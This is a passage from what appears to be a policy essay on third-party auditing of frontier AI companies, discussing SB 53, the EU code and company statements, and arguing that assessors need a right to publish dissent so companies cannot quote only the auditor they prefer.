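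The companies will therefore hire auditors before they must have the standards in place, which is close to the problem Cotra describes. An auditor can confirm in January that a company has a monitoring team, but without an agreed standard, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the team is any good.

SB 53, the EU code and the listed December commitments don't specify what should happen when assessors disagree. Industry descriptions present outside assessment as supplementary rather than decisive. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that it can complement internal safety work, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as a source of additional evidence.

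Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers and OpenAI's dispute procedure for embedded assessors come closer to addressing dissent, but both mainly cover disagreements between an outsider and the company. If two outsiders disagree with each other, a company could still quote the one it prefers. The contracts the six companies are about to sign could prevent this by giving every assessor the right to publish a dissent and the evidence behind it.
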